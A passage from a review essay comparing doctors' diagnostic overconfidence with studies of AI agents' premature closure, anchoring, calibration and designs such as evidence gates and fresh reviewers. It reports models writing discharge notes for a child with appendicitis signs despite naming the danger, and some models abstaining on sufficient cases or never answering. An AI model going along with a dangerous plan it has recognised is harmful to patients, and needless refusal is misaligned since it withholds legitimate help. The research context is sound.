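Feedback closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but mainly because the interns got better at reading X-rays. On difficult X-rays, where a doctor most needs a warning, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy whatever feedback the interns had received. *R*² on averages shows only that more confident interns tended to be more accurate, not that an intern could pick out their own wrong readings.

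A session of 12 or 20 cases can't rule out that years of good feedback would help. Such feedback may have helped ward nurses, who soon find out whether a worry was justified.

### Suggesting diagnoses early

Other remedies don't ask doctors to examine their own reasoning. They change what the doctor has to reason with.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, built a program that shows GPs a list of possible diagnoses as soon as they enter the patient's main complaint. They tested it in mock consultations, with actors playing patients who had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. Each of 34 GPs saw six patients without the program and, on another day, six different patients with it.

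Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 12 consultations. The GPs also managed the patients' problems better. They did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer, and the actors were equally satisfied. The session with the program always came second, so practice could have contributed to the gain, but accuracy did not clearly improve from one patient to the next within either session. The same team had found a benefit in two earlier randomised experiments with computer-simulated patients, in Britain and Greece.

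The conditions were favourable because the program covered only three complaints and academic GPs had helped to draw up the lists for these particular patients. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* reviewed studies of programs that produce such lists. Most of the studies were poor, and the review found no evidence that the programs diagnose better than clinicians, though they may still help clinicians who use them.

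It is less clear why the lists work. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues looked for the reason in three experiments, including the two that measured how doctors' certainty changed (*Presenting diagnostic alternatives early in the diagnostic process to reduce cognitive biases*). They expected the lists to reduce overconfidence, lengthen the search for information and make GPs more willing to change their minds, but found no clear and consistent effect on any of these.

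Suggestions meant to make GPs reconsider had the opposite effect when the list included the GP's own diagnosis. GPs then changed their diagnosis in only 9% of cases, compared with 18% without suggestions and 19% when the list left their diagnosis out. They may have taken its presence on the list as confirmation.

Timing may explain the contrast with the mock surgery. Kourtidis and colleagues asked the GPs for a diagnosis before showing them the list, while in the mock surgery the list appeared before the GP had asked the patient anything further. A list may help by bringing a disease to mind before the doctor has settled on another, but do little to change a diagnosis the doctor has already made. That would fit at least the version of the knowledge account in which the doctor knows the disease but doesn't think of it in time.

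Inaccurate diagnostic suggestions can also cause errors, according to evidence cited by Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. In the Swedish study of ear infections, wrong suggestions made participants less accurate but no less confident.

### A second doctor

A colleague new to the case can catch an error that the first doctor doesn't suspect, as newcomers to a control room sometimes did. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reviewed 120 cancer cases, 30 from each of four types. In 13 of them (11%), the second opinion changed the diagnosis in a way that altered treatment and was likely to matter to the patient. The rate ranged from 3% for bowel cancer to 17% for head and neck cancers. However, the review counted changes in diagnosis, and the second doctor may not always have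 been right.

Disagreement between two doctors can also be a sign of error, even when neither feels unsure. Suppose two doctors each get 70 of 100 cases right and their errors are independent. The second will be right in 21 of the 30 cases that the first gets wrong, so comparing their answers would flag at least 70% of the first doctor's errors. They will also disagree in 21 of the 70 cases that the first gets right. Disagreement would therefore predict the first doctor's errors with an AUROC of at least 0.70, compared with about 0.64 for the faculty internists' doubts in Friedman's study.

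Assuming that the two doctors err independently makes a second opinion look more useful than it is, because a misleading case misleads both. If the second doctor were right in only 15 of the 30 cases, the AUROC could fall to 0.64, no better than the internists' own doubt. If the second doctor heard the first's diagnosis beforehand, their errors would presumably be more alike.

Combining opinions by majority vote has the same limits, because it makes a group less accurate on cases where most of its members make the same mistake. If three independent doctors are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But if a case has one tempting wrong answer and each doctor has a 40% chance of avoiding it, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

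### Gains and costs

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help. The first two rows overlap because some workplace tools are forms of reflection.

| Remedy | Evidence | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in set steps | Meta-analysis and a supportive review, but no benefit for students in one trial | Effect size 0.38 | 5–7 minutes a case; Lambe's students abandoned 40 right answers and corrected 30 |
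| Checklists and other short tools | Meta-analysis of 26 experiments | Effect size 0.20 | About 2 minutes a case for brief reflection |
| Early suggestions | Three experiments by one team | 8.5 points in the mock surgery | 20–40 minutes to learn; no clear rise in tests; errors when suggestions are wrong |
| Unguided second look | Monteiro's residents and one group of Mamede's physicians | About 2 points | 17–79 seconds a case; Monteiro's residents abandoned 3 right answers and corrected 16 |
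| Second opinion | Review of 120 cancer cases | Changed 11% of diagnoses | Another specialist's time |
| Feedback on accuracy | Three small experiments | Better calibration, on easy cases only | Less confidence in right diagnoses |
| Training about bias | Mostly negative trials | None shown | Teaching time |

Early suggestions rank third because the evidence comes from only one team, but their gain was close to the nine or ten points estimated for guided reflection, and they did not clearly lengthen consultations. Second opinions may deserve a higher rank, but a review of records is not strong enough evidence to justify one.

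Nearly all these gains come from written or acted cases that researchers chose for their difficulty. On an ordinary ward most diagnoses are right, so doctors have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to abandon by mistake. Monteiro's residents corrected 3.7% of their faulty diagnoses and abandoned 1% of their right ones. If doctors did the same with 1,000 patients at the Swiss error rate of 15%, they would correct five or six wrong diagnoses and abandon about eight right ones. The second figure rests on only three abandoned answers, and doctors are probably less likely to abandon an easy diagnosis than a hard one. Still, a remedy that helps on hard cases could do harm if doctors applied it to every patient. To apply it selectively, they would need a way to tell which diagnoses are likely to be wrong.

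## Tests of whether AI agents register their own unreliability

Like doctors, AI agents would need to check far fewer of their conclusions if they could tell which ones were likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this in ways that are impossible with a doctor, such as running the same case ten times from the start or reading the numbers inside a model while it works. Several teams have used medical cases, which are the closest match to the studies of doctors, but they did not test doctors on the same cases.

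### Answering without enough information

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on American medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. They gave all 500 to five language models, which could choose an option or decline if none was appropriate. The models still chose an option for 55% to 81% of the altered questions. With questions from African medical schools, the range was 53% to 82%.

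Exam questions normally have a right answer, so it is partly sensible to pick the best of the remaining options. In a second round, the researchers told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average rate of answering fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also got fewer of the unaltered questions right. The other four models chose an option about 18 percentage points less often when no right one existed, and their accuracy on unaltered questions dropped by only one point on average.

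The new instruction contained no information about any particular question, so these four models must already have had some signal that distinguished the two kinds of question. Without the instruction, they mostly didn't act on that signal.

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 health conversations from HealthBench and on 191 requests that physicians wrote to elicit unsafe advice. The table shows the share of responses that counted as premature closure, before and after the researchers added a safety instruction.

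| Model | No right option (MedQA) | Health conversations | Requests designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

In the health conversations, the models responded to danger in the patient's account much more often than to gaps in their own information, a difference the averages hide. When a conversation lacked important details but contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more 81% of the time. When details were missing but the situation might have been urgent, they failed to recommend prompt care only 19% of the time.

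Premature closure has a broader meaning here than in the studies of doctors. When a patient described unexplained hand tremors, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes, some interim advice and a recommendation for follow-up care. This counted as a failure because the model answered before it had the missing details, even though it hadn't settled on one diagnosis. The classifications came from an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest failure rate in the ordinary conversations. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well.

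One of the misleading requests was for notes sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics. The child had a fever, several classic signs of appendicitis and three days of pain in the lower right abdomen. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 pointed out the risk but went along with the plan. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 also endorsed it, sometimes after naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A model that identifies the danger and then writes the discharge notes has the relevant signal but fails at the third link, which is acting on that signal. This failure may come partly from a tendency to do what the user asks.

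Caution led to more needless abstentions with psychiatric records. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduced Safe-Psych, a test built from 1,048 patient notes at a Romanian hospital. Two psychiatrists read each complete note and decided whether it contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged about 9% of the notes insufficient. Nine models then read the complete notes and were allowed to abstain, but most of them diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases. Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more careful, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

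In general, the models that diagnosed fewer of the cases with insufficient information also abstained on more of the cases with sufficient information. This pattern would appear if the models differed mainly in how cautious they are, and much less in how well they recognise missing information. The psychiatrists also found the distinction hard. They agreed on 90% of the notes, but most notes were plainly sufficient, and their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. A missing exam option is easier to detect, which may be why abstaining did so little harm to the models' performance there.

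### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes in up to five stages, starting with the patient's symptoms on admission. The psychiatrists had marked the earliest stage at which a diagnosis was justified. When prompted only for a diagnosis, the models usually gave one too soon. When a case needed more information at the first stage, Claude Opus 4.6 requested it over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than a tenth of the time.

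This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the prompt asked for a diagnosis and the test ended the case as soon as the model gave one. The models could not revise a working diagnosis, as a doctor can the day after admitting a patient. As expected, the premature diagnoses were less accurate than the timely ones, since they were based on less information. When the prompt allowed the models to ask for more information or abstain, they made fewer premature diagnoses and more timely ones, but they also left many patients without a diagnosis.

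The test was probably lenient in one respect. The psychiatrists chose the stage after reading the whole note, so they may have placed it earlier than they would have with a real patient. If so, the diagnoses that counted as premature would also be premature by a stricter standard.

A model that keeps asking questions can still ask about the wrong thing. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions, asking up to 20 questions before listing their diagnoses. None of the six models named exactly the right set in more than 10% of these interviews. Many lists were wrong because they included conditions the patient didn't have. Even when the patient had only one condition, GPT-5.6 listed that condition and no others at most 27% of the time.

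To test for anchoring, the team took simulated patients with two equally serious conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening once with findings from the first condition and once with findings from the second. GPT-5.6 found the condition that opened the consultation about twice as often as the other, and its most common answer was the opening condition alone. Both versions used the same patients, so the difference came from the opening findings and not from one disease being easier to recognise.

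GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%, when the opening included symptoms that both conditions shared. But it named both conditions in only 32% of cases, up from 27%, so most of the gain came from answers that left out the first condition. The model seems to have treated the two diseases as competing explanations, despite instructions not to stop at one.

Asking more questions did not help GPT-5.6. When Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20 questions, its working list held an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. Oskamp's psychologists also gained little accuracy from reading more pages about the same man. Their confidence rose as they read, but Kesmen and colleagues tracked only the model's list of diagnoses, not its confidence.

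GPT-5.6 also missed second conditions when it received the patient's full record at the start. The same records contained enough information for a simple statistical classifier to identify most of the pairs of conditions. The classifier presumably had an advantage because it could learn the patterns in this artificial set of patients.

Some models do revise a wrong first diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the choice of long-term treatment. In each round, the model had to request test results one at a time before giving a diagnosis. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 68% of the marks.

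In 323 of the 630 completed attempts, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of those (66%) it was still not fully right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, but the marking also became stricter. Of the 307 first diagnoses that were fully right, 156 no longer counted as fully right in the last round. In most of these, the model named the correct disease but left out its genetic subtype or risk group. In one case, models correctly changed their diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia as results came in, but still lost marks for an incomplete classification. The stricter marking must also have kept some of the 212 from counting as corrected.

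Models differed widely in how often they corrected a faulty first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 together corrected 13 of their 14, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of its 14. The counts are small, but they suggest that failure to revise is not a fixed property of language models.

The decline in requests for information was more general. On average, the models obtained 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third. Several asked for only one or two items before answering, so they never saw the genetic results that the treatment depended on. Models that obtained more of the results were more accurate (correlation 0.69), though this may be only because better models do both.

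The models' written reasoning gave little warning of these gaps. An AI evaluator scored 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 of the models. It rated 91% above a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning and found faults such as anchoring or premature closure in only 9%. Accuracy across all 32 models was 56%. Models with higher-scoring reasoning still tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56), although the study's abstract describes the two as decorrelated. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' failures with those of novice clinicians, but they tested no clinicians.

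### Stable runs and correct runs

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it has settled on an answer. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Mehta and Datta ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents, and compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the same step. They measured similarity by the angle between the lists, with a score of 1 meaning that two lists point in the same direction. If all ten runs have similar hidden states by the fourth step, the agent has probably settled on one approach.

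The more alike the hidden states were at step four, the less the ten runs varied in length (*r* = −0.35). This correlation accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions, and much of it arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have both similar hidden states and similar behaviour. Overlap in retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better (*r* = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta allowed for it, the hidden states added almost nothing to the prediction. On hard questions, the hidden states were unrelated to stability.

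Similarity also did not show whether the agent was right. It averaged 0.90 on the 62 questions that the agent usually got right, and 0.93 on 21 others where the agent kept giving mostly the same answer but was nearly always wrong. The difference could be chance, and a warning signal would have been lower on the questions the agent got wrong. Mehta and Datta also tried to predict from the hidden states whether a single run would be correct, and the AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

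In an experiment with prompts, runs were 28% less variable with an instruction to commit to one strategy than with filler text of the same length, but accuracy was about the same (91% and 90%).

Mehta and Datta found the link between similarity and stability in their main model, Llama 3.1 70B, and two others, all from 2024. Correctness may be easier to predict from the hidden states of newer models.

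### Predicting which runs will fail

The uncertainty of an agent's latest step can be a poor guide to the whole run. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides a step's uncertainty into the part that remains once the earlier steps are fixed and the part inherited from those steps. Suppose an agent chooses almost at random between two readings of a task, and each reading leads to one obvious next action. After that choice, the next action looks completely certain. But it is as uncertain as the choice of reading, and all of that uncertainty is inherited. Measuring only the uncertainty that remains at the latest step would miss this, much as a morning medical team misses that the night team's diagnosis of pneumonia was only probable.

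*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested two common measures of a model's confidence on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. One measure, the confidence that the model Qwen3.5-27B stated when asked, separated successful runs from failed ones no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 for the airline and 0.52 for the shop.

The other measure was the probability that the model had assigned to the words it wrote, and its AUROCs were 0.21 and 0.30. Both are well below the level of guessing, though Ma and colleagues describe them as close to it. On the airline tasks, a failed run had more probable wording than a successful one about four times out of five. Reversing the signal would give a good warning of failure if that pattern were dependable, but it did not hold up in the team's larger experiment, where the same model's word probabilities gave an AUROC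 of 0.55 on customer-service tasks.

Ma and colleagues developed RUPA, a method based on how the steps of a run depend on one another. It treats each message, action and result as a point in a network and links it to earlier points. The agent's own steps start with an uncertainty score based on the probabilities of their words. Outside results, such as search output, start with a higher score if they contain errors, are empty or conflict with one another. Each new step then inherits uncertainty through its links. A link counts for more if the new step repeats an earlier action or responds to an error, and for less if the earlier step is further back.

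Suppose an agent repeats a search that failed two steps ago. The failed search has an uncertainty score of 0.9, the step in between has 0.2, and the wording of the new step has only 0.1. With the researchers' settings, the link to the failed search has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the link to the step in between has a weight of 0.35. (This leaves out a further adjustment for each type of link.) The weighted average of the two earlier scores is

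(0.76 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.2) / (0.76 + 0.35) ≈ 0.68

RUPA gives this figure a weight of 70% and a running average of recent uncertainty, here 0.50, a weight of 30%, which produces about 0.63. Adding the new step's own 0.1 brings the total to 0.73, although the wording alone would have suggested that the step was safe.

The table compares word probability, the best earlier method for each model, and RUPA. Each figure is the average AUROC across customer service, command-line tasks, and general research questions.

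| Model | Word probability | Best earlier method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Word probability was therefore close to useless for some models and fairly good for others. RUPA improved on the best earlier method every time, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. It helped most in the research-question runs where MiniMax-M2.7's wording showed the least uncertainty. In those runs, word-level measures did no better than guessing, while RUPA reached an AUROC of about 0.85.

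In failed runs, the step with the highest risk score was usually a near-repeat of an earlier one. The fixated anaesthesia residents similarly kept returning to the same treatment. But Ma and colleagues report this only for failed runs, and successful agents may repeat themselves too.

RUPA runs outside the agent and reads its trajectory, so these results bear on the first link by showing that a run can contain signs of coming failure. They don't show that the agent registers those signs, and the one test of stated confidence suggests that it often doesn't.

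### Long runs built on an early guess

In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked agents to update the user instructions for open-source software after a change to the code or a report that something was missing. The team examined 1,267 of the resulting edits and traced their faults back through the agents' trajectories. In 27% of them, the agent decided early that the task was narrow, such as a name change or a one-page edit, and ignored evidence that did not fit. In 30%, the agent stopped looking once it found the first plausible page to edit.

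Liu and colleagues found no clear relationship between the cause of a failure and the length of the trajectory. An agent could stop investigating after a few steps and then spend a long time drafting and polishing, so a long trajectory doesn't show that the agent considered alternatives. The family doctors who settled on a pulled muscle, by contrast, finished sooner than their colleagues, so their haste was at least visible in the time they took.

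The agents also put no more work into harder tasks. Liu and colleagues judged each task's difficulty by how well the other agents did on it. The correlation between difficulty and an agent's effort was about 0.03, whether they measured effort by the text the agent processed, the number of events in the run or the number of actions with tools. Models can also put too much work into easy problems. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model used nearly 1,000 tokens, or fragments of text, to work out 2 + 3.

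Some agents left a statement in place even though they had found evidence against it. One agent, documenting the software installation tool Helm, began by stating that the new version uses a certain method by default for both installations and upgrades. Later in the document, it correctly explained that software installed with the previous version keeps the old method unless the user switches, but it didn't correct the opening.

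The percentages come from looking back at work with known faults. Only 1.3% of the edits had no significant defect, so the audit can't show how often an early, narrow reading of a task leads to a good result. Reviews of misdiagnoses have the same limitation. Two of the researchers also work for a company that builds documentation agents.

Agents show all these failures even though they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Programming gives an agent frequent feedback, because code that won't run reveals a mistake even if the agent didn't suspect one. A misleading instruction page or a wrong diagnosis gives no such signal at the time.

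Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models, meaning how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but according to Hu and colleagues, no major model release since has included an explicit evaluation of calibration. They also say that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text and become less so when developers train them to give the responses people prefer. Poor calibration matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because a bad decision about whether to check or ask for help affects every later step.

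### Comparing models with doctors

Models already outperform physicians on some diagnostic tasks. Handler and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model did better than clinicians on several tests of reasoning, including real emergency department cases. That study compared the quality of their answers. Comparing their doubt would require measuring the confidence of both doctors and models on the same cases, which none of these studies did. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that language models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, but it does not concern doctors making diagnoses.

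The first link is a signal that varies with the chance of being wrong. The AUROCs for this link are hard to compare between physicians and agents, because an AUROC depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The faculty internists' doubts about difficult cases gave about 0.64, and agents' word probabilities gave between 0.46 and 0.82. Suppose an agent succeeds at 45 of 50 easy tasks and 5 of 50 hard ones, and has the same high confidence on every easy task and the same low confidence on every hard one. Its AUROC is 0.90, but on the hard tasks alone its confidence would predict success no better than guessing. The internists saw only difficult cases, so they had less chance to score well in this way.

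Stated confidence is the closest thing to a common measure of the second link, noticing the signal. The headache doctors were about four points more confident when they were right, while Qwen3.5-27B's stated confidence did not predict whether it would succeed. However, the doctors were judging a few lines of text, and the model had to rate a long conversation with many steps. The comparison also includes only one, fairly small model.

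CLIMB's test of anchoring resembles the experiments in which Kostopoulou and colleagues steered doctors towards one of two diagnoses. In both, the researchers varied which disease came first. Slightly more than half of the steered doctors ended up favouring the diagnosis they were steered towards in one experiment, and fewer than half did in a later one. GPT-5.6 found the disease that came first about twice as often as the other. But the doctors were choosing between two explanations of a fixed set of findings, whereas GPT-5.6 chose its own questions. Its patients also had both diseases, so an answer with only one was always incomplete.

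The evidence on doctors and on models matches most closely on the third link, where several studies recorded whether harder cases led to more searching. Meyer's internists asked for more reference material on the harder cases. The models in CLIMB asked hardly any more questions when a patient had four conditions than when the patient had one. Neither group widened its search much, although the doctors' cases were hard because the symptoms were misleading and the models' because there was more to find. The results on time differ more. Dermatologists took longer over the photographs they were more likely to get wrong, while the documentation agents' effort did not follow the difficulty of the task.

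## Agent designs that do not rely on felt doubt

Doctors often fail to notice that a diagnosis has gone wrong, and agents often answer without enough evidence. Developers can build in checks that happen whether or not the agent doubts its answer. The studies of doctors suggest four such checks: keeping a written record of the alternatives, deciding in advance what counts as enough evidence, bringing in a reader who is new to the case, and checking most carefully before actions that are hard to undo.

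Developers can also restart an agent on the same case, run ten copies of it at once, or delete a conclusion from its context, the text that the model works from. A hospital can't do any of this with a doctor. For example, a doctor who has thought of pneumonia can't go back to not having thought of it. But copies of a model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake.

### A written record of the alternatives

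Doctors who wrote down possible injuries in trauma patients missed fewer injuries. The family doctors in the distortion experiments went wrong mainly by underrating the rival diagnosis. Both findings suggest that an agent should write down its alternatives, with the evidence for and against each.

*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea with a system called SLEUTH. After every search, the agent has to rewrite three lists. The first holds confirmed facts, each with its source. The second ranks the possible answers and links each to the facts that support or contradict it. The third holds open questions, the most important of which determines the next search. The test questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, required the agent to find and combine several facts.

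On the 405 hardest questions, which took four such steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53.1% right with SLEUTH and 42.0% as a standard agent without a record. Most of the gain came from the list of facts, since an agent that kept only that list got 49.9% right. Adding either the possible answers or the open questions alone did not improve on this, but adding both produced about 13 more right answers. Free-form notes did not improve on the standard agent (41.7%). The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping facts with their sources than for keeping alternatives.

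The record also has to be compulsory. A second model, GLM-5, kept the lists on only about 15% of its turns when Liu only requested them in the prompt. It got 29.9% of the hardest questions right this way, compared with 37.8% as a standard agent. Liu then made the instructions more explicit and had the program reject any reply without the lists, after which GLM-5 kept them on 99% of turns and got 48.9% right.

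SLEUTH never removes a confirmed fact, so a misreading can stay on the list until the end, as Liu acknowledges. The same problem occurs when "probable pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" by morning. In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain (2026) proposes giving every premise a status (draft, contested, committed or rejected) that can change as evidence arrives. This is a position paper and reports no experiments.

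When one step hands its result to another, the alternatives need to go with it. *LProp* describes a method that passes on a set of possible answers, with a level of support for each and a compressed numerical summary of the reasoning behind it. When new evidence arrives, the method combines the inherited support with the support from that evidence:

new support = (1 − *α*) × inherited support + *α* × support from the new evidence

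The weight *α* runs from 0 to 1. The method then raises or lowers each answer's percentage according to how the evidence supports or contradicts it, and rescales the total to 100%. Suppose an earlier step passes on answer A with 70% support and B with 30%, and the new evidence alone would give A 20% and B 80%. With *α* at 0.5 and no further adjustment, A falls to 45% and B rises to 55%, so the agent changes its answer to B. If the earlier step had passed on only "A", the agent would have had to think of B again.

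The researchers tested the method on two small models and four sets of questions. In all eight combinations, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than four rival methods, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the best rival. It also used 61% fewer tokens than a method that stores written explanations and reflects on them, and 71% fewer than UProp, which samples many alternative decisions.

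The method corrected more errors than passing on only the probabilities, so "70% sure of A" leaves out information the next step can use. It also did better than a 128-token text summary, though a longer summary might have done as well.

The method requires access to a model's hidden states, which rules out models that developers can reach only through a text interface. It also fixes the list of possible answers at the start, so it would not help an agent that never thought of the right answer. People in emergencies have the same problem when they consider every cause except the true one.

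### Deciding in advance what counts as enough

Among the family doctors who saw the man with chest pain, those who diagnosed a pulled muscle asked for less information than the others but were no less certain. A doctor's sense of having enough evidence is therefore a poor guide to when to stop gathering it, and an agent's may be too.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,050 cases from published medical reports. They gave a model ten possible diagnoses and then revealed the patient's findings one at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, the model could wait or give a diagnosis, which was final. For each case, three AI models had independently marked the earliest point at which the evidence ruled out all but one diagnosis. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed exactly. On average, this point came at about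 the 21st finding.

All nine models were prompted to wait until the evidence excluded every other diagnosis, but each sometimes answered before that point. Kimi-K2.5 did so in 16% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 99%. The instruction was much like the one that made Handler and colleagues' models abstain more often.

The models were often capable of doing better. Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had given a wrong diagnosis too early and showed it the evidence up to the marked point. Its leading diagnosis was then right in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. The researchers read the leading diagnosis from the probabilities the model assigned to the ten options, not from an answer it generated.

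They then tested a gate that stops a model from answering too early. If the decisive evidence comes with the 12th finding and the model tries to answer after the seventh, the program blocks the answer, deletes it from the conversation and reveals the next finding. It does the same for any other attempt before the 12th finding. After that, the model can answer or keep waiting, but it isn't told that it has enough evidence.

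The table shows results for four of the nine models. Its accuracy figures cover only the cases that each model originally answered too early.

| Model | Cases answered too early | Right without the gate | Right with the gate | Gain over all 1,050 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% | 7.9 points |
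| Kimi-K2.5 | 166 | 45.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 points |

Across the nine models, the gate turned 33% to 51% of these cases from wrong to right and 2% to 6% from right to wrong. In some of the latter, the model never gave an answer once it was free to do so.

A real agent can't use this gate, because nobody knows in advance which finding will settle the case. The result shows how much early stopping hurts performance, but part of the gain is to be expected from seeing more evidence. A practical rule would have to specify the necessary evidence beforehand. For example, it could forbid diagnosing muscle strain in a 60-year-old with chest pain before an ECG has been done. Such a rule can prevent only mistakes its author foresaw.

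Letting the models reason for longer did not stop them from answering too early. When Feng and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of seven models, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, all seven answered too early in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. By contrast, residents who took more time over written cases did no worse than those who worked quickly.

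### Agents that never commit

A rule against answering early can make an agent more likely to never answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11% of Feng and colleagues' cases, but in 60% it never answered, even after seeing every finding. It got 34% of the cases right, fewer than some weaker models.

Much of this waiting came from the way the researchers ran the test. At each turn the model saw a list of all its earlier actions, which by the 20th finding might be "wait" 19 times. It was partly repeating that pattern rather than holding out for stronger evidence. In a trial with 200 cases, showing it only its last two actions cut the share of unanswered cases from 56% to 36%. Changing the format of its replies and how the program tracked them cut that share further, to 12.5%, and accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75%.

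SLEUTH had a similar problem. Each run had a limit of 20 turns, and on the hardest questions 24.7% of runs reached the limit without an answer. In 92% of those runs, the right answer was already in the text the agent had gathered. Liu concluded that the agent finds the answer but keeps checking it.

The remedy was a timed prompt. Once the agent had used a set share of its turns and had confirmed at least two facts, the program told it to stop searching and answer from its record. Liu varied the timing:

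| Prompt to answer | All questions answered correctly | Ran out of turns | Correct when the agent answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 6 | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| Turn 14 | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| Turn 16 | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

Without a prompt, a quarter of the questions went unanswered. An early prompt got nearly all of them answered, but a larger share of the answers were wrong. Prompts between turns 10 and 14 gave the best results, and the exact turn within that range made little difference.

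The gain at turn 14 is smaller than the 92% figure suggests. Compared with no prompt, about 55 more of the 405 runs produced an answer, but only about 16 more produced a correct one. If the prompt did not change the other runs, fewer than a third of the extra answers were right. In many of the unfinished runs, the agent may have seen the right answer without recognising it, much as Lambe's medical students listed the right diagnosis and then chose another.

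The same prompt barely changed the standard agent's result, which went from 42.0% to 42.2%. An agent with no organised record seems to have little to base an answer on when prompted. A prompt to commit doesn't by itself improve the answer. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, such a prompt made runs more alike but no more accurate.

The best time to prompt the agent depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If wrong answers do no harm, prompting at turn 14 is the best choice in the table. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, never prompting is better. Without a prompt, the agent gives about 49 right and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions, a net score of 22. With a prompt at turn 14, it gives 53 right and 37 wrong, a net score of about 16.

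### A reader who is new to the case

In nuclear control rooms, crews usually needed someone with a fresh point of view to help them abandon a wrong explanation. This remedy is easy to apply with AI agents, because a developer can start a new copy of the agent at any time.

Feng and colleagues included a reviewer of this kind in a larger system. When the agent proposes a diagnosis, the program gives the same evidence to the same model in a separate context. The reviewer has to say which findings favour the proposed diagnosis over the others, and whether any missing information could change the choice. It must support its answer with exact quotes from the patient's record, and the program checks that the quotes appear there. If the reviewer does not approve the diagnosis, the agent has to wait for the next finding.

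The reviewer is only partly independent. It doesn't see the agent's earlier actions, but it sees the proposed diagnosis, so it could interpret the evidence as favouring that diagnosis, just as the family doctors did.

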